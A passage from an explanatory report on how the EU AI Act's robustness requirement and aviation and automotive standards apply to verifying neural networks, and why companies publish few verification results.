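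Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It mentions inputs designed to make a model err, which include adversarial perturbations, but leaves the choice of countermeasures open. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, but they are late. In December 2025, the Spanish regulator's robustness guideline, AESIA (2025), listed the European standard on accuracy and robustness as in development. The related draft cybersecurity standard, CEN's *prEN 18282*, reached public enquiry in May 2026.

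Article 15 also applies to aircraft only indirectly. The Act leaves aviation to its own regulator, which is why EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as a response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15. Cars, which have their own approval rules, are in a similar position.

Deadlines play a small part in these documents. In Cofer's outline of the aviation standard, engineers must check a network's performance and its compatibility with the target hardware, but the programming follows traditional methods, so worst-case execution time presumably falls under the rules for ordinary avionics software. The properties in ISO/IEC 24029-2 concern what a network computes, not how long it takes, and Article 15 sets no time limits. None of these documents appears to require a verifier that finishes within a control period, so a company that built one would gain no obvious advantage in certification. A fast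 monitor could help more. Cofer recommends run-time assurance as one of several tools and cites an existing aviation standard for it, ASTM F3269-17.

### Why companies publish so little

Some reasons why so little is published are documented. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that verifying a network with a logic solver requires complete access to its structure and weights. If a carmaker keeps those secret, nobody outside the company can verify the network this way. University researchers therefore work on prototypes, networks they train themselves, or open substitutes such as simplified relatives of ACAS X.

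Christensen and colleagues report that an earlier published study of safety nets did not disclose the details needed to reproduce its results, and they released their own networks and code partly for that reason. Aerospace companies also have to consider export controls. The first page of Cofer's slides carries a notice that they contain no export-controlled technical data.

Some results are missing because of technical limits rather than secrecy. These limits prevented proofs for Abinsula's object detector and for the satellite's algorithm as a whole.

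Liability and security are plausible reasons for companies to publish little, but the evidence for them is weaker. If a manufacturer published a counterexample and a similar accident followed, a court could conclude that the manufacturer had known of the danger. Publishing a network's weights would make it easier to compute adversarial perturbations. The reports on the mirror, the parking system and the satellite mention neither concern as a reason to withhold results, so we can only infer that these concerns influenced the companies.

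Certification records could contain successful proofs that were never published. EASA advises authorities to consider which documents, test evidence and audit access they need from a company, but this evidence goes to the authority, not the public.

Such hidden proofs are probably rare for the most critical functions in civil aviation. Christensen and colleagues cite demonstrations that conventional certification processes can accommodate machine learning up to the middle of the safety scale, for example in a network that recognises runway signs. Above that level, a company needs methods specific to AI, and the rules for those are still drafts. Secrecy about commercial details also does not always conceal the method. Airbus's use of proofs for conventional software became public, although the company has released no cost figures.

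Verification is harder to detect in cars, because outsiders can test only how the finished car responds. A carmaker may have verified a small controller before production without telling anyone. It is less likely to have proved robustness for a full-size camera network, because verifying even much smaller networks is still difficult with published tools.
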